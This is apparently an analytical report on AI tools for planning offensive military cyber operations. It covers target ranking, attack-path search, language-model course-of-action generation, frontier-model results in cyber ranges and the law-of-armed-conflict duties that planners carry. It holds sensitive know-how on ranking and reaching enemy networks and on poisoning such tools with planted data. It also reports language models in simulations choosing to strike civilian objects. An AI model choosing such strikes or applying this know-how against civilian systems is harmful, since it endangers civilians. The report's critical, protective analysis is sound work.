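Suppose the list includes a hospital's network, which scores 10, 9 and 0 because the hospital treats the enemy's wounded officers and its network is poorly protected. It totals 7.7 and ranks above both A and B with the first set of weights, but totals 5.8 and comes last with the second. Adding a fourth score for lawfulness would not solve the problem, since a high enough military value could still outweigh a low lawfulness score.

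A candidate target therefore has to be confirmed as lawful before the software ranks it. A candidate that fails this test gets no score, and one whose status is unknown is left off the list until its status is established. Giving an unknown candidate 5 out of 10 for lawfulness would treat missing information as partial evidence that the target is lawful.

AI can help with the screening by matching candidate targets against no-strike lists and flagging signs of civilian use. Wrongly admitting a clinic is a more serious mistake than wrongly excluding an army server, because the clinic could then be attacked, whereas an analyst can put the server back. It therefore makes sense to let software remove candidates provisionally but to let only people admit them. The duty to verify targets and the proportionality rule still apply to every system that passes.

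*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) supports keeping the gate outside the model. It reports 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions, and all three models tested sometimes chose to strike civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These were older, unmodified commercial models in invented crises, so the figures don't predict how a current military product would behave. But they show that replacing one model with another can greatly change the legal risk, which matters to a command that plans to switch freely between suppliers.

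### Ranking by position in a network

Another family of methods scores a system by its connections. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The score of page *i* is

PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*j*)/*L*(*j*)

where *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *j* that links to *i*, *L*(*j*) is the number of links on page *j*, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1. Each page gets a small basic score plus a share of the scores of the pages that link to it, so a link from an important page is worth more than one from an obscure page. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

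Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Cyber Target Importance Quantification and Ranking Algorithm*, adapted this for cyber targets with South Korean defence funding. They replaced pages with computers, set *d* according to how critical the computers in each part of the network are, and multiplied the result by a measure of each computer's exposure to known software flaws. Their algorithm ranks targets that staff have already vetted. It has no term for civilian harm. The researchers leave collateral damage to a separate assessment of a target's "suitability", which they don't quantify.

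That omission matters more here than in a weighted sum, because ranking by connections favours shared infrastructure. The storage under the booking server is linked to the army, the grain distributor and, from the eighth day, the pharmacy wholesaler, and each new civilian customer can raise its rank.

The method also assumes that the staff has a good map of the network, as defenders usually do. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) predicts which machines an intruder is likely to target by combining measures such as how easily each machine can be reached with a score for its sensitivity. The sensitivity score carries half the weight in an illustrative ranking. An organisation can take this score from its own risk registers, but a staff planning against an enemy has no such register and knows only the connections that its intelligence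 has found.

Kim and colleagues appear to have published the only test of a method for ranking cyber targets. They ran their algorithm on a reconstruction of the network attacked by Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. The two kinds of industrial controller that Stuxnet had attacked ranked highest, with scores of 9 and 8.95, ahead of a server with 8.45.

This is encouraging but very weak evidence. The researchers knew the right answer beforehand, chose the criticality scores themselves, and tested only one scenario. They didn't compare the ranking with one by human analysts. They also conclude that the results will allow commanders to "issue correct operational guidelines", but a difference of 0.05 between first and second place is weak support for that claim. In a 2024 literature review, *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, Maathuis also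 found a gap in research on AI designed around its human users in this field. For now, the case for using AI to rank cyber targets relies on analogy with threat intelligence, network defence and air strikes.

### Stale, planted and lopsided data

The Minab strike is the clearest recent example of stale data. Officers drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026). The school building had once been part of the neighbouring military base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that review might not have helped, because people with the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence had gone unheeded, according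 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials have said Maven helped to identify top-priority targets in that campaign. It is unclear whether Maven's ranking of targets played any part in this strike. But a ranking tool would have had the same trouble as the reviewers, because the old record was complete and consistent, though no longer true.

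A server can change its function overnight, so evidence about it can go out of date much faster than evidence about a building. Software can give the evidence an expiry date, after which the target leaves the list until somebody checks it again. This works better than lowering a target's score as its evidence ages, because a high military value can then make up for old evidence.

An enemy can also plant false data. Qian added one misattributing sentence to reports on which the models had given confident judgements. In 45 trials per model, that sentence overturned between 95.6 and 100 per cent of the judgements. Even a sentence explicitly marked as unrelated led models to attach a fake software flaw to an incident in up to 26.7 per cent of cases. Rankings by network position can be manipulated too. Website owners used to raise their PageRank by setting up "link farms", clusters of pages that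 linked to each other, and an enemy could similarly raise a decoy server's ranking by surrounding it with false traffic. The enemy might want to waste an operation, or to steer it into a clinic and publicise the result.

Requiring a second source helps only if that source is independent. Software that counts mentions will treat five reports that copy one original as five sources instead of one.

A ranking tool can favour well-documented targets even when nobody is trying to deceive it. A well-documented system has a score in every column, while a poorly documented one has gaps, and if the software fills those gaps with zeros, the second system drops in the ranking. Analysts then study the top-ranked systems, which adds to the information about them. Qian's results show that frequent mention is an unreliable guide to relevance. Picking the most-mentioned items made the extraction of hacking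 groups much more precise, but made the extraction of attack techniques slightly worse. The message server that the software ranked 31st in the river crossing may have ranked low simply because it was poorly documented. A staff can counter this bias by marking gaps as unknown and reserving some analyst time for promising targets it knows little about.

### Showing a commander how firm the ranking is

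A's total of 7.2 looks more exact than the estimates behind it. Suppose A's military value of 9 depends on last year's intelligence, and analysts now think the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 9. With the first set of weights, A's total then lies between 5.7 and 7.2, a range that includes B's 6.4. A stays ahead only if its military value is above 7.4. If every value from 6 to 9 is equally likely, A comes first about 53 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than B.

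A sensitivity test does the same for the weights. If military value and feasibility stay in their original ratio of 5 to 3 while the weight on civilian dependence rises from 0.2, the order flips at about 0.31. A briefing officer can explain this without algebra by telling the commander that A ranks first unless the commander wants civilian dependence to count for nearly a third of the decision.

When planners have 340 candidates and time to develop only twenty, which systems make the top twenty matters more than their order within it. A useful display would show which systems make the top twenty under every reasonable set of weights, which ones drop in and out, and which just miss, along with the age of the main evidence for each. Software can produce this without advanced AI by rerunning the ranking thousands of times with slightly different scores and weights.

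Confidence figures from language models need more care. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Qian's models typically claimed confidence of 80 to 90 per cent or more, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers were right. A commander who saw "90 per cent" beside the name of a server's owner would be badly misled.

Asking a model the same question several times gives a better signal. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI in threat intelligence, keeps an item only if it appears in at least two of three runs. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) ran each model ten times on the same input and reported a range for its accuracy. Qian found that the items a model repeated most often were more likely to be correct, and concluded that people can use such signals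 to decide what output to review first, but not to establish that it is true.

Running the model repeatedly measures only how consistent its answers are. Ten runs on the old Minab file would probably all have identified the site as a naval base, and the range shown beside the answer would have been narrow. The commander's screen should therefore show the age and independence of the sources separately, next to the confidence figure.

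## How does software generate and compare attack paths and courses of action?

Once the booking server is on the target list, the staff planning the river crossing need a way to reach it and a plan for what to do there. An attack path describes the way in, while a course of action also covers the effect on the target, the timing, the limits operators must respect and the point at which they should stop. Research on attack paths comes mostly from network defence, where testers look for weaknesses in their own side's systems, and research on drafting courses of action comes mostly from land warfare. Neither provides direct evidence about an offensive cyber planning tool, though the methods are more transferable than the test results.

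### Attack graphs as maps to search

An attack graph consists of states joined by possible actions. A state describes what a team has achieved so far, such as which machines it can use. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the team can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards if it works. *CloudLens* (2024), a study of cloud security, arranges the graph in alternating layers of states and actions. Software finds an attack path by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, much as a satnav finds a route on a map.

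Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, traces attack graphs to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) describes methods for building them that range from checking which machines connect to which, to model checking and automated planning. In model checking, software looks for any sequence of events that would break a stated rule, such as "no outsider can read the payroll", and each violation it finds is an attack path. Attack trees are similar, but a person usually writes the tree and the computer only calculates the combined costs and probabilities. Hoffmann points out that, unlike a search, such a tree can't reveal a combination of steps its author never thought of.

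In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) used automated planning to show defenders what a malicious insider in a small office might try. Their model had 56 kinds of action, and the planner typically produced a plan of a few dozen steps in less than a second. An analyst could ask for the plan with the lowest risk of detection, or rule out any plan whose risk exceeded a fixed limit.

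Their main difficulty was choosing the level of detail. A coarse model produced uninformative two-step plans, while a detailed one took a lot of work to build and went out of date after minor changes to the network. Experts who reviewed the work thought the model would have to be about ten times larger to represent a real organisation.

The security company Core Security has sold a testing tool based on automated planning since 2010. Hoffmann, who advised the company, shows that when there is only one target machine, its model reduces to finding the shortest path through a graph. The tool still gives users several paths, because the "optimal" answer from such a crude model is, in Hoffmann's words, "relevant, but not reliable".

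Later methods need less of this hand-built knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that score well, so somebody has to build a good simulator instead of a good list of steps. *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods* applies this technique to a video game modified to include sea and undersea forces, and uses expert knowledge to reduce the number of actions the program has to consider. A language model can propose steps from a written briefing without a graph or simulator. This saves a lot of work, but it leaves a reviewer with no list of preconditions to check unless the staff ask for one. Outsiders do not know which of these methods GHOSTCREW uses to predict its paths.

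### Working out a route's chance of success

The simplest estimate for a path multiplies the chances of its steps:

P(route) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose the software finds two routes to the booking server. The longer one has three steps, each with a 0.9 chance of working, and the shorter one has two steps at 0.8. The longer route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and the shorter with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the software puts the longer route first. (A shortest-path program can do this sum by giving each step a length of −log *p*, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities.)

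Now suppose an analyst overestimated one step of the longer route, and its real chance of success is 0.7. The route's total falls to 0.567 and the order reverses. The longer route stays ahead only if that step's chance is above 0.79. Few analysts could say with confidence whether a step on an enemy network has a chance of 0.75 or 0.85, but the ranking here depends on it. A gap in the map can also reverse the order. If the longer route needs a fourth step that nobody knew about, with a chance of 0.8, its total is 0.583.

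Tools often multiply stand-alone probabilities for each step, which also assumes that the steps are independent. Each figure should be the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023), for example, lists independence among its assumptions. Steps through a single organisation's network are rarely independent, because the same people set up the machines and the same rules govern them.

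*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which models detection from the defender's side, handles this more carefully by fixing the network's hidden configuration before multiplying probabilities along the route. A planner could do the same for the chance of success, then average over the configurations that seem possible. Suppose the enemy's administrators are equally likely to be lax, in which case every step of the longer route works, or strict, in which case each step has a 0.8 chance of working. Each step still averages 0.9, but the whole route's chance of success is 1 with lax administrators and 0.512 with strict ones, which averages 0.756.

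That average is close to the original 0.729, so assuming independence barely changes the overall estimate. But the assumption hides what the commander most needs to know, that the route will probably work against lax administrators and has only about even odds against strict ones. If the shorter route stays at 0.64 in both cases, it is the better choice against strict administrators. Finding out whether the administrators are strict would help more than refining any of the step probabilities.

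Hidden structure matters even more when a step fails. Hoffmann describes models that treat a 0.3 chance of success as independent on each try, so an attacker who keeps trying is bound to succeed eventually. After ten tries, the calculated chance of success is 97 per cent. But if 0.3 means that three in ten machines of this type have the configuration the step requires, repeating the step on the same machine doesn't help, and the chance after ten tries is still 30 per cent. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each action only once per machine.

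A fuller remedy is to account for uncertainty in the planning, starting from beliefs about how the network might be set up and revising them after each observation. Hoffmann and two co-workers built such a model, a partially observable Markov decision process. Solving it took so much computation that they could do so directly for only one machine, and had to split larger networks into single-machine problems. Computers are much faster now, but the model still needs starting beliefs, and Hoffmann called the question of where to get them "wide open".

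### Why the likeliest route may not be the best plan

Suppose the longer route crosses a bus company's network, whose servers are in a neutral country. The success figure is still 0.729, but the two options now look very different. The entries below are invented, and the detection figures assume a 5 per cent chance of discovery at each step.

| Criterion | Longer route | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|
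| Chance of success | 0.729 | 0.64 |
| Civilian risk | Could interrupt bus services | No civilian system known on the route |
| Reversibility | Booking server within an hour; bus company's systems unknown | Booking server within an hour |
| Chance of staying undetected | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Escalation | Could draw in the neutral country | Stays inside the enemy's network |

The longer route is nine percentage points more likely to succeed but worse on the other four criteria. A commander might still choose it if the crossing would fail without the cyber operation, but many would accept the lower chance of success to stay out of a neutral country's servers. Detection should be listed separately from failure because the operation could fail unnoticed, or it could succeed and be discovered the same afternoon, causing the force to lose its access elsewhere.

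When no option is best on every criterion, software can remove those that are worse than another option on some criteria and better on none. The remaining options form a Pareto front. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives a small example. A system has two components, and an attack on either costs 10 but works only if that component has also failed by accident, which happens half the time. Attacking neither component costs 0 and never succeeds, attacking one costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5, and attacking both costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.75. None of these options beats another on both cost and success, so these two criteria alone don't determine which to choose.

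In the same example, an attacker who can see which component has failed before acting gets the same 0.75 for a cost of at most 10. A planning tool should therefore offer looking first as a separate option, although in a real operation the extra look may need its own authority and may be discovered.

Planners who borrow methods from network defence also need to check what those methods count as a gain. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* searches for the greatest expected damage an attacker can do within a budget, which suits a defender who wants to know the worst case. If a military staff used the same calculation unchanged and entered the bus company's losses as damage, the software would rate the route higher because of those losses.

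A better arrangement would let staff set a hard limit on the use of civilian networks. The planner built by Boddy and colleagues could treat detection risk this way, or as something to minimise. If the commander forbids routes through civilian systems before the search begins, the software will never propose a route through the bus company. The limit works only for networks that somebody has marked as civilian on the map. Estimating how far harm would spread beyond the route requires a different model.

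### How staffs build and compare courses of action

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how a staff tests its draft courses of action by wargaming, which means playing each one through against what the staff expect the enemy to do. Under doctrine, each course of action must also be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its balance of risk and advantage, suitable for achieving the objective, and distinguishable from the others.

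By that last test, the two routes to the booking server are arguably one course of action with two variants, since both make it unavailable for the same 36 hours. A tool that shows a commander five such routes is therefore not offering five separate courses of action. Altering the train orders or bombing the rail bridge would each be a separate course of action.

Software could make this work more consistent as well as faster. *Cyber Security Decision Support for Remediation in Automated Computer Network Defence*, a Canadian defence study by Dondo, observes that experts choosing between defensive options have to combine conflicting sources and may interpret the same risk differently. It is harder to say how well software does this work, and the best-documented experiment concerns tanks rather than cyber operations.

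In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a system they built at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They gave the model extracts from military doctrine and a fixed list of orders. A user supplies the mission, the terrain and the positions of both forces. The model returns a named plan with an order for every unit, and revises the plan when the user types a comment.

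The researchers tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges and destroy 17 enemy units. Each version of the system produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs based on reinforcement learning, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The best version, after two rounds of comments, came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

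That was impressive for a general-purpose model not trained for the game. But the model lost more friendly units than the other methods, probably because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human and the other programs could react throughout. The game is also nearly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge, so running each plan ten times adds little information, and the 50 runs are closer to five trials. The enemy followed a script. The two human comments were fixed sentences that told the model how to use its aircraft and divide its forces, so the improvement after them partly reflects the quality of that advice.

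The score awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat and each friendly loss. It did not account for civilians. The model was instructed to explain why its plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, but it was asked for only one plan at a time, and the experiment did not measure whether the plans in a set differed meaningfully.

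The Army has kept developing the system. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it at a large exercise in California in July 2026, where soldiers could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. It calls the system an experimental testbed, and its announcement contains no measurements.

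Park and colleagues, who work for or with South Korea's defence establishment, propose an architecture that covers the whole planning procedure for general military operations. Language models would read the orders, other models would combine images, speech and sensor data into a picture of the enemy, and a simulation would compare the options. They report no experiments. They want the system to explain its recommendations and the commander to make the final decision.

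They also argue that, given good data on routes, forces and the enemy's positions, current AI can generate all possible courses of action. This is hard to accept literally, because in the StarCraft scenario 16 units with just five possible orders each could combine in about 153 billion ways. Any practical system has to leave out nearly all of them, so it matters how the system chooses which to keep. They give probability of success, estimated damage and reliability as examples of criteria for the final comparison. The architecture maps hospitals and other civilian sites at an earlier stage, but civilian harm is not a separate criterion when the options are compared.

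### Frontier models in test networks

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4-Turbo, and the best evidence on cyber tasks comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. It tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long chain of steps without human help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Both ranges simulated small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them.

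The institute then built harder ranges. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This range has stronger security controls than the first, and its builders did not plant a route for the models to find. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with the quickest taking a little over five hours and costing about $50 in computing.

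These results show that current models can find multi-step attack paths that no person laid out for them, at low cost. The AI Security Institute saw a similar result in a defensive check, when a model found a five-step path for less than £150. Engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A planning staff also needs a reliable estimate of the chance of success before anyone acts. The ranges measure whether a model reaches its objective, but a model can be excellent at that and still estimate its own chances poorly. Twelve successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that figure applies only to the network tested. Because all twelve runs took place on the same range, they count as a single observation of how results vary from one network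 to another.

Test conditions also differ from those of a military operation. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy's stronger controls brought conditions closer to those of an operation, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which matters less here because a military customer might have them removed. A model that can set off alerts and try again faces a much easier problem than a team that, two days before a river crossing, may lose its access after one alert.

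None of this is a reason to expect models to fail on a real network. Within a few releases, they went from failing every attempt on the hardest range to succeeding every time, and they may soon improve as much on a test with active defenders. Even then, a staff would need to test the model on many varied networks, recording its forecast before each attempt, to learn whether attempts given a 0.73 chance of success succeed about 73% of the time.

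### Options that share an assumption, and options nobody sees

A reserve route is worth less to a commander when both routes depend on the same assumption. If the two routes to the booking server are independent, both fail about 10 per cent of the time (0.271 × 0.36). But suppose both depend on the server being in the part of the network where the map shows it, and the staff are 80 per cent sure of that. If each route's own chance of success is unchanged, the chance that both fail rises to about 21 per cent. The commander could not see this increase from the two separate success figures.

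Software can build the same assumption into every option it generates or compares. Park and colleagues propose wargaming all the friendly options against the single most likely enemy course of action, so if the enemy does something else, every comparison rests on a wrong assumption. Asking a language model for more plans helps little if it writes them all from the same briefing. The enemy may even have planted the assumption. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) studies how defenders can use a network's attack graph to choose false information to plant about the network and mislead anyone planning to attack it.

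A staff can test whether its options really differ by listing each one's assumptions and removing them one at a time. If every option fails when the server has moved, the commander has one plan in several versions. Bombing the rail bridge would still be possible, which is a reason to keep it in the comparison even if nobody wants to do it.

Missing options are harder to notice, as with the message server. A display limited to routes with a success rate above 0.7 would hide the one that avoids the bus company. A search also can't return a path that needs a step missing from its model. Hoffmann warns defenders not to conclude that a network is safe just because the model contains no attack. Likewise, planners may have a route that spares civilians even when the software finds none.

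*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's armed forces that has been designed but not built, and suggests a useful way to test it. The test would compare the software's recommendations with courses of action defined by experts, counting how many recommendations matched and how many of the experts' options the software missed. It would also report results by length of task, because agents become less reliable over longer sequences.

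The count of options the software missed is the more useful of the two for a commander, because a recommendation that matches nothing on the experts' list may be a mistake or an idea they didn't have. This count works only if the experts draft their options before they see the software's. In the river crossing, two officers could spend an afternoon drafting options from the commander's guidance, with the ranked list and the route display switched off.

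## What does the law of armed conflict require of those who plan a cyber operation?

One option for the river crossing, bombing the rail bridge, is certainly an attack in the legal sense. Governments disagree about whether another option, making the booking server unavailable for 36 hours without breaking any equipment, is also an attack. If it is, the staff must follow detailed rules to protect civilians. If it isn't, they have a general duty of care and face a few other limits, all of which lawyers have worked out much less fully.

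### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Article 49(1) defines an attack as an act of violence, but the violence can lie in the effects, so code can qualify. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an online guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes wide agreement that an operation is an attack if planners can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. Several states, including Denmark and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a power cut that kills patients in intensive care. The substation on the coalition's restricted list supplies a hospital, so disabling it could be an attack even though the code only switches it off.

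Experts disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a non-binding study by an international group of experts. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth, most of the group treated loss of function as damage only if restoring it requires replacing physical components. But the ICRC treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack.

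Ireland supports the broader definition of "attack" because an operation that disabled civilian banking or electricity might otherwise escape essential rules. Israel argues that physical damage has always been part of the legal term. It points out that nobody has treated economic sanctions or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks, and it sees no special rule for cyber operations. But it accepts that a loss of function can lead to physical damage, as when a power cut at a military airfield causes an aircraft to crash.

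The last column of this table applies each test to the booking server.

| Position | Test | Server unavailable for 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Expected death, injury or physical damage | Not an attack |
| Tallinn Manual majority | As above, plus loss of function that requires new physical parts | Not an attack |
| France | System stops providing its service; if the effect is temporary, the enemy must act to restore it | Depends on who restores it |
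| ICRC | Operation designed to disable a computer or network | Attack |
| Costa Rica | Disabling a system, even temporarily and reversibly | Attack |

Under the French test, a condition that protects civilians might also release the staff from the rules on attacks. The commander insisted that the coalition's own operators be able to restore the server within an hour. If they do so, the enemy may have nothing to repair, and the operation could fall below France's threshold for an attack. France limits this problem by saying that it applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to all its offensive cyber operations in armed conflict.

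The American test is harder to apply. According to Bobenrieth, the test in the Pentagon's law of war manual is whether the effects would count as a use of force if someone had caused them by traditional physical means. It is not obvious how that applies to a server that goes offline and comes back undamaged.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions on cyberspace. Twelve take the broader view, six take the narrower one, and six leave the question open. Most governments have said nothing, and the counts depend partly on how one reads short diplomatic texts. For example, New Zealand refers to loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and put New Zealand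 in the narrower group, while CCDCOE lists it in the broader one. Lawyers in a coalition could easily disagree about whether disabling a particular server counts as an attack.

### Whether data is an object

The rules on attacks protect civilian "objects". If data is an object, deleting it is damage, and civilian records have the same protection as civilian buildings. Opponents say the word has always meant something visible and tangible. Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have addressed the question. Seven treat data as an object, Israel and Denmark do not, and two want more study. Israel and Denmark still accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

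The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create a serious gap. Its examples of such data include medical records, tax records, bank accounts, election lists and companies' client files, so the grain distributor's order book might qualify. But the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska's account of an expert workshop, calls the essential-data test impractical and notes that it is hard to decide when data has stopped being essential.

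Biggio and Kastelic illustrate what depends on the answer with an imagined operation against a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. If the operation is likely to start fires, everyone agrees it is an attack. On the narrow view, however, the proportionality assessment includes the damaged buildings and servers but not the lost records. If the operation deletes data without causing physical damage, then on the narrow view it is not an attack.

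The broader view restricts the attacker, but it also makes military data a possible target in its own right, so planners could delete the simulations and leave the building standing. Biggio and Kastelic suggest that the law might even require them to do so.

Developers of software that forecasts civilian harm have to take a side in this dispute, whether or not they realise it. If they count only physical damage, the grain distributor's lost orders will appear on the commander's screen as zero. An officer from a country that protects civilian data could mistake that zero for a finding about the network, although it results from the developers' choice of which harms count under the law.

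### Who plans or decides

If the coalition treats the server operation as an attack, Articles 51 and 52 of Additional Protocol I apply. They forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects, as well as indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. Article 57 sets out what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do to comply with these prohibitions.

The treaty does not limit that phrase to any rank. The commander decides, and the officers who choose twenty of the 340 candidates and draft the options are planning in any ordinary sense. The phrase is much harder to apply to an engineer who set the ranking tool's default weights at a company two years earlier, with no particular attack in mind. The software can't fill the role. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) argues that humans must make legal determinations, such as whether an attack is lawful, but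 may use computer analysis to help them.

Civilian engineers who maintain a tool alongside troops may lose their protection from attack if that work counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. The experts at Klonowska's workshop disagreed about how long that loss would last. Some limited it to the time an engineer spends changing the system, while others extended it to the whole time the engineer is available to do so. An engineer might therefore become a lawful target without planning attacks under Article 57.

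### Verifying the target

Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and has no special protection. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, for military action, planners must presume that it is not. A model's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that a school's computer room serves the army leaves considerable doubt. The presumption is less useful for a rented server, which may have no normal purpose.

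Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that verification has to cover every stage of an AI tool's use, and that some precautions are outside the operator's control. For the railway, lawyers would first decide whether servers that book troop trains are lawful targets. The staff would then decide whether software should sort the candidates and which features it should use. Heavy traffic before dawn, for example, is a poor feature if bakeries also produce it. After that, someone has to check each result and confirm that the address still leads to the same machine. An officer who checks only the final recommendation would probably miss a bad choice of features.

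The American missile strike on a school in Minab shows what can happen when verification fails. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, and that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement four and a half months later. The strike reportedly relied on outdated intelligence, so a planner who verifies an AI assessment should check how old its evidence is and look for evidence that the model did not use.

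What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including time. Klonowska reports that a fast operation may leave time for fewer precautions, so it can sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI output without checking it further. But workshop participants also worried that people would skip checks because the process is automated, rather than because the enemy has left them no time. The coalition has nine days, and if its staff run out of time because their software produced 340 candidates, they will have a weak case that checking was not feasible.

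### Choosing the means and the target

Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This duty applies even if the expected harm is too small to make the attack disproportionate. The staff therefore have to consider whether the shorter route, or a different method, would be practicable and cause less harm than the route through the bus company's network. If the software was set to maximise the chance of success, they may need to run it again with instructions to spare civilian systems.

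Article 51(4) also prohibits means of combat that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of data-wiping malware that spreads uncontrollably through a data centre. A planner should reject such an option before comparing its success rate with those of other options.

The coalition could have more trouble with Article 57(3), which applies when planners can choose between several military objectives for a similar military advantage. They must select the one whose attack they expect to pose the least danger to civilian lives and civilian objects. The message server ranked 31st carried the same train orders as the booking server, and attacking it posed less risk to civilians, but the staff looked only at the top twenty and so never compared the two.

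It is debatable whether that breaks the rule. The message server was harder to reach, so a lawyer could argue that it did not offer a similar advantage, or that attacking it was not a real choice. Someone would have had to examine the server to know. A tool that drops such alternatives can leave the commander unable to apply Article 57(3), even if people carefully review the remaining target.

### Judging proportionality and stopping an attack

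To apply the proportionality rule, planners have to decide what counts as civilian harm. Costa Rica includes civilian computers' loss of function. A commander who takes this view needs an estimate of any physical damage and of how many civilian systems would stop working and for how long.

The military advantage also has to be specific to the attack. A score of 9 out of 10 for military value may help to sort a list of targets, but the commander can't learn from it how long the attack would delay the enemy's reserves. The planner has to supply that figure and explain the evidence for it. The experts on the panel Bobenrieth describes added that a state that automates its forecast of harm must have confidence in the information and protect the system from poisoned data. Even if the forecast is sound, someone must still judge whether the harm is excessive, and it is disputed whether software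 could make that judgement.

An approved attack must still be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The wording of this duty does not limit it to planners, so it can also apply to the operator carrying out the attack.

In the example, the unit learned on the eighth day that a pharmacy wholesaler had moved its data onto the shared storage. Suppose monitoring software had recorded the move overnight but nobody had read the alert. Lawyers could disagree about whether the danger had become "apparent", but a staff that wants to comply should send such alerts to someone with authority to stop the operation.

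Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Warning the railway would probably let the enemy protect the server, so the coalition would rely on the exception.

### What applies to operations that are not attacks

A staff that takes the narrow view of "attack" must still follow Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Israel's position, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, is that armed forces cannot blatantly disregard harmful effects on civilians even when an operation is not an attack. This standard is much less demanding than doing everything feasible to verify a target, but it still rules out ignoring the grain distributor. A planner could hardly show constant care without asking what else depends on the server.

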